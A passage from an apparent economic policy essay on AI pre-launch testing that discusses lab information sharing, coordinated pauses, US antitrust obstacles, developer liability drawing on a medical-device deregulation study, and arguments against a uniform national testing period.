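AI developers could share what they learn from tests or agree on a minimum testing period. Sharing results raises k, the speed at which tests find flaws. In the starting case from the launch-date formula, doubling k cuts the best testing time from 9.9 weeks to 5.8 and the chance that testing misses the flaw from 5 percent to 3. A common testing period keeps a careful company from losing its lead. If the leader and a rival both wait four more weeks, the gap between their launches stays the same.

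AI companies already share some safety information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum has an arrangement for sharing safety information, but few details are public. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results. Those models were already on the market, so the tests didn't delay or reveal an upcoming launch.

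A more ambitious idea on Felstead's list is a coordinated pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and alerts other developers, who stop similar work too. They all resume once they understand the danger and have dealt with it. This removes some of the penalty for finding a problem, because without a coordinated pause, the company that tests most thoroughly is most likely to have to stop while the others continue.

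American competition law makes such agreements risky because it forbids competitors from restraining trade unreasonably. Felstead's main concerns are agreements that restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or share sensitive business information. A shared testing period keeps finished products off the market, so it looks a lot like restricting output. Sharing test results seems safer, but it could still reveal when a rival plans to launch.

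Courts don't accept safety as a general excuse for restricting competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements among competitors about safety. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development and installation of pollution controls, partly by agreeing to introduce them on the same date. The companies settled without admitting that they had conspired. If AI developers agreed on how long to test their models, the agreement could likewise keep any of them from testing longer.

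In 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on when competitors could collaborate. Anthropic asked for guidance on AI safety that year. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation, and proposes clearer guidance or new laws modeled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. A testing period set by law would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

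### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability raises s directly, without requiring a regulator to know how long a test should take. *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), a study of medical devices by the economist Parker Rogers, provides the best evidence that liability can replace some testing before launch.

Rogers examined what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a less regulated class, comparing them with similar devices that didn't change class. The strictest class requires clinical evidence, and getting a device through it costs a company $75 million on average, according to an industry survey. The class below it costs $24 million and delays a product by ten months. The lowest class mostly requires a company to register.

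When devices such as soft contact lenses moved from the strictest class to the middle one, serious adverse events rose slightly, but not by more than chance could explain. When simpler devices such as ventilator tubing moved from the middle class to the lowest, serious adverse events fell significantly.

Rogers attributes much of the fall to lawsuits. A company that had met the middle class's requirements could cite its compliance as a defense in court. Deregulation removed that defense, so companies had more reason to prevent injuries. Two patterns support this explanation. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which can't escape a large judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. And in a later round of deregulation, after courts had already stopped accepting the defense, safety didn't detectably change.

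A testing rule for AI could therefore backfire if passing the tests protected a developer from lawsuits. It would set a minimum for testing while reducing s, and developers might do no more than the minimum.

However, the result may not apply to the most dangerous AI models. Rogers studied mature devices whose ways of failing were already well known, and argues that review before launch is worth more when people are still discovering how a product can fail. New AI models are still at that stage.

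A bigger obstacle is that a company can't pay more than it has. In the starting case, a flaw does $1 billion of damage and the firm bears $200 million of it. If the damage were $10 billion and the firm could still pay only $200 million, the firm would still test for 9.9 weeks. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would test for 25.6 weeks. The gap is widest for the worst disasters, such as a pandemic started with the help of an AI model. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too.

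Liability should work better for ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice, where the damage is smaller and a victim can point to a particular answer. In the EU, new product-liability rules that cover software, including AI, are due to apply from December 9, 2026. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent.

### The case against one testing period for everyone

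A uniform testing period lets developers test without losing ground to each other, but it also delays whatever good the products do. By early December 2020, COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, and extra weeks of vaccine trials did real harm even though the first doses could have reached only a small part of the population. One benefit of releasing an AI model early is that defenders can use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers do. Giving selected defenders early access, as the June executive order proposes, preserves part of that benefit during the testing period.

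The right length also differs between models. A month may be too long for a small update and far too short for a model with new abilities. Anthropic had trouble even with a fixed schedule it set itself. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between reassessments of its models from three months to six because teams were doing frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

A required period may help leaders keep their position. The leader keeps selling its current model while a challenger waits, and a startup with no other product may run out of money. Rogers's results suggest that heavy requirements do keep newcomers out, since the number of new entrants rose by 600 percent after devices left the strictest class. But those requirements cost tens of millions of dollars and often took years to meet. Four extra weeks would be a much smaller burden for a company that can afford to train a leading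 AI model.

The hardest objection is that a national rule doesn't bind developers abroad. The American vaccine timetable didn't affect Russia's. If Chinese developers are working in parallel and three months behind, a four-week period that applies only to American companies cuts the American lead to about two months. A country can apply the rule to everyone who sells there, as the EU does. That affects foreign companies with customers in that country, but it does little about a model whose weights anyone can download from another country.
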